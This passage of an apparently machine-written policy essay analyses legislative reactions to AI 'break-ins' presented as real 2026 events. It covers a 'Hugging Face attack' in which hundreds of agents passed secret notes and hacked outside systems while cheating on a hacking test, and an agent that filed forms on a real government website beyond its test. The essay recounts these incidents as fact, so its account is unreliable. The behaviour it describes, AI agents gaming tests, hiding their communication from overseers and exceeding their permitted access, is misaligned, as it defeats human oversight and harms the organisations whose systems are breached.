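Scholars had noticed the pattern long before AI. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Gisela Sin called it a "commonplace assertion" that new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples range from Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about meatpacking that helped pass the food and drug law of 1906, to the Union Carbide gas leak in Bhopal, India.

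Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some change policy and others don't. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his later finding that state and local governments do learn from disasters, but only rarely. But a government can pass a law after a disaster without learning the right lesson from it.

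Advocates often have a bill ready before the disaster that makes it popular. This happened in 1938 and 1962, and it partly happened in Congress in the summer of 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a wave of proposals that followed the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act was one of them, but its sponsors had released many of its provisions in June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

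Some of the proposals fit the incident better than others. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face incident when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Better tracking might have caught the attack. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They may have good arguments for the ban, but the attack is a weak one because the agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test.

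The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. This habit, known as the availability heuristic, can lead to deadly mistakes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads in the following year as a result.

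The Hugging Face attack is unusually memorable because hundreds of agents left one another secret notes. The agent that filed practice visa forms on a real government website also crossed the boundary of its test, but that incident is less likely to be remembered. Legislators who want to guard against this bias toward memorable stories could ask whether they would support a proposal if they had read the same facts as a row in a spreadsheet.

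Vivid events can also correct an earlier underestimate of risk. Birkland (2009) noted that attention to terrorism was arguably "too low" before September 11, particularly among the public. The availability heuristic leads people to underestimate disasters that have never happened, because they have no example to remember. Some legislators may have taken AI risk too lightly before 2026 for that reason. Psychology explains why opinion moved after the break-ins, but it doesn't establish whether the new level of concern is justified.

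### Carnegie, the American Enterprise Institute and the sceptics

Ziosi and colleagues wrote that formerly hypothetical risks have become "serious, documented concerns". Both of their examples involved hacking. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws, and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The claim is right about those risks, but it is too broad if readers take it to include the risks of biological weapons or of an AI system permanently escaping control, which remain hypothetical. The word "concerns" also makes the claim easier to defend, as it did in SB 53's findings.

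Like Ziosi and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, supports making developers disclose what they know, but for a different reason. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey called compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. His reason does not depend on the break-ins. The same reason counts against part of California's November plan, because the state's baseline standards might be out of date soon after officials wrote them.

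Bailey's colleague Bronwyn Howell argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing frontier models, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone. This is a strong point about the size of losses, because a hospital with good backups loses less in an attack, whether the attacker is a rogue agent, a criminal with an open model or someone using no AI. It was also Hugging Face, the victim, that alerted OpenAI.

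Supporters of frontier laws can reply that one developer can repair its test environment more cheaply than thousands of hospitals and water utilities can rebuild their networks. They can add that only the developer can read its agents' messages before the agents attack anyone. Neither reply refutes Howell's argument, because he asked for both kinds of regulation to get equal weight.

The libertarian Cato Institute is warier of new law. Londono (2026) warned in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want "heavy-handed" regulation, and hoped that the threat of a presidential veto would produce something lighter. But Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the audits in the companies' voluntary agreement with the White House, because they might reveal flaws "before any harm materializes".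 By praising the audits for that reason, Cato gives up the argument that safety checks should wait for a disaster. Its remaining objection is to who controls the checks, since it wants companies to choose their own auditors and doesn't want the government to license them.

The strongest objection to the Carnegie forecast is that safeguards can improve too. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, and Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake. Both problems have ordinary engineering solutions. If developers fix them faster than models get better at hacking, incidents will become rarer. Ziosi and colleagues may be right that the opposite is more likely, but the break-ins alone are too little evidence to tell, because they come from only a few months and a few companies.

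The sceptics' argument is weaker if it relies on the absence of a catastrophe so far. If 80 similar incidents have passed without one, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe is below about 4 percent per incident. At 80 incidents a year, a 4 percent chance would mean about three catastrophes a year. The record so far can barely rule out even that rate, which is higher than almost anyone believes.

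Supporters of regulation also have an argument that doesn't depend on incidents. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so they should start before they know how dangerous AI will be, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it. This is a persuasive reason to hire experts and set up a reporting office, but a legislature can't use it to decide when that office should be able to shut a model down.

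### How far the break-ins should change a legislator's mind

How much new evidence should change an estimate of danger depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose that before the break-ins a legislator thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI was on course for a catastrophe. She judges that such break-ins would be three times as likely if AI was on that course as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is (0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9), or 25 percent.

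A colleague who started at the same 10 percent agrees on every fact about the incidents, but he thinks any capable agent would break out of a badly built test, whether or not a catastrophe was coming. He judges the break-ins only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so his estimate rises to about 12 percent.

The difference could change their votes. In the earlier example of a legislature considering disclosure rules, acting at once made sense above a 17 percent chance of danger if only the rules could settle the question. In that case, the first legislator would switch from no to yes after the break-ins, while her colleague would still vote no. If outside research would settle the question anyway, the threshold was 50 percent, and both would still wait. Neither would be close to the 83 percent needed for rules that the legislature could never repeal.

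They should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Anthropic's four break-ins all had the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. An agent that damaged physical equipment without being told to, or that kept going after its developer tried to stop it, would be much harder for the second legislator to explain away.
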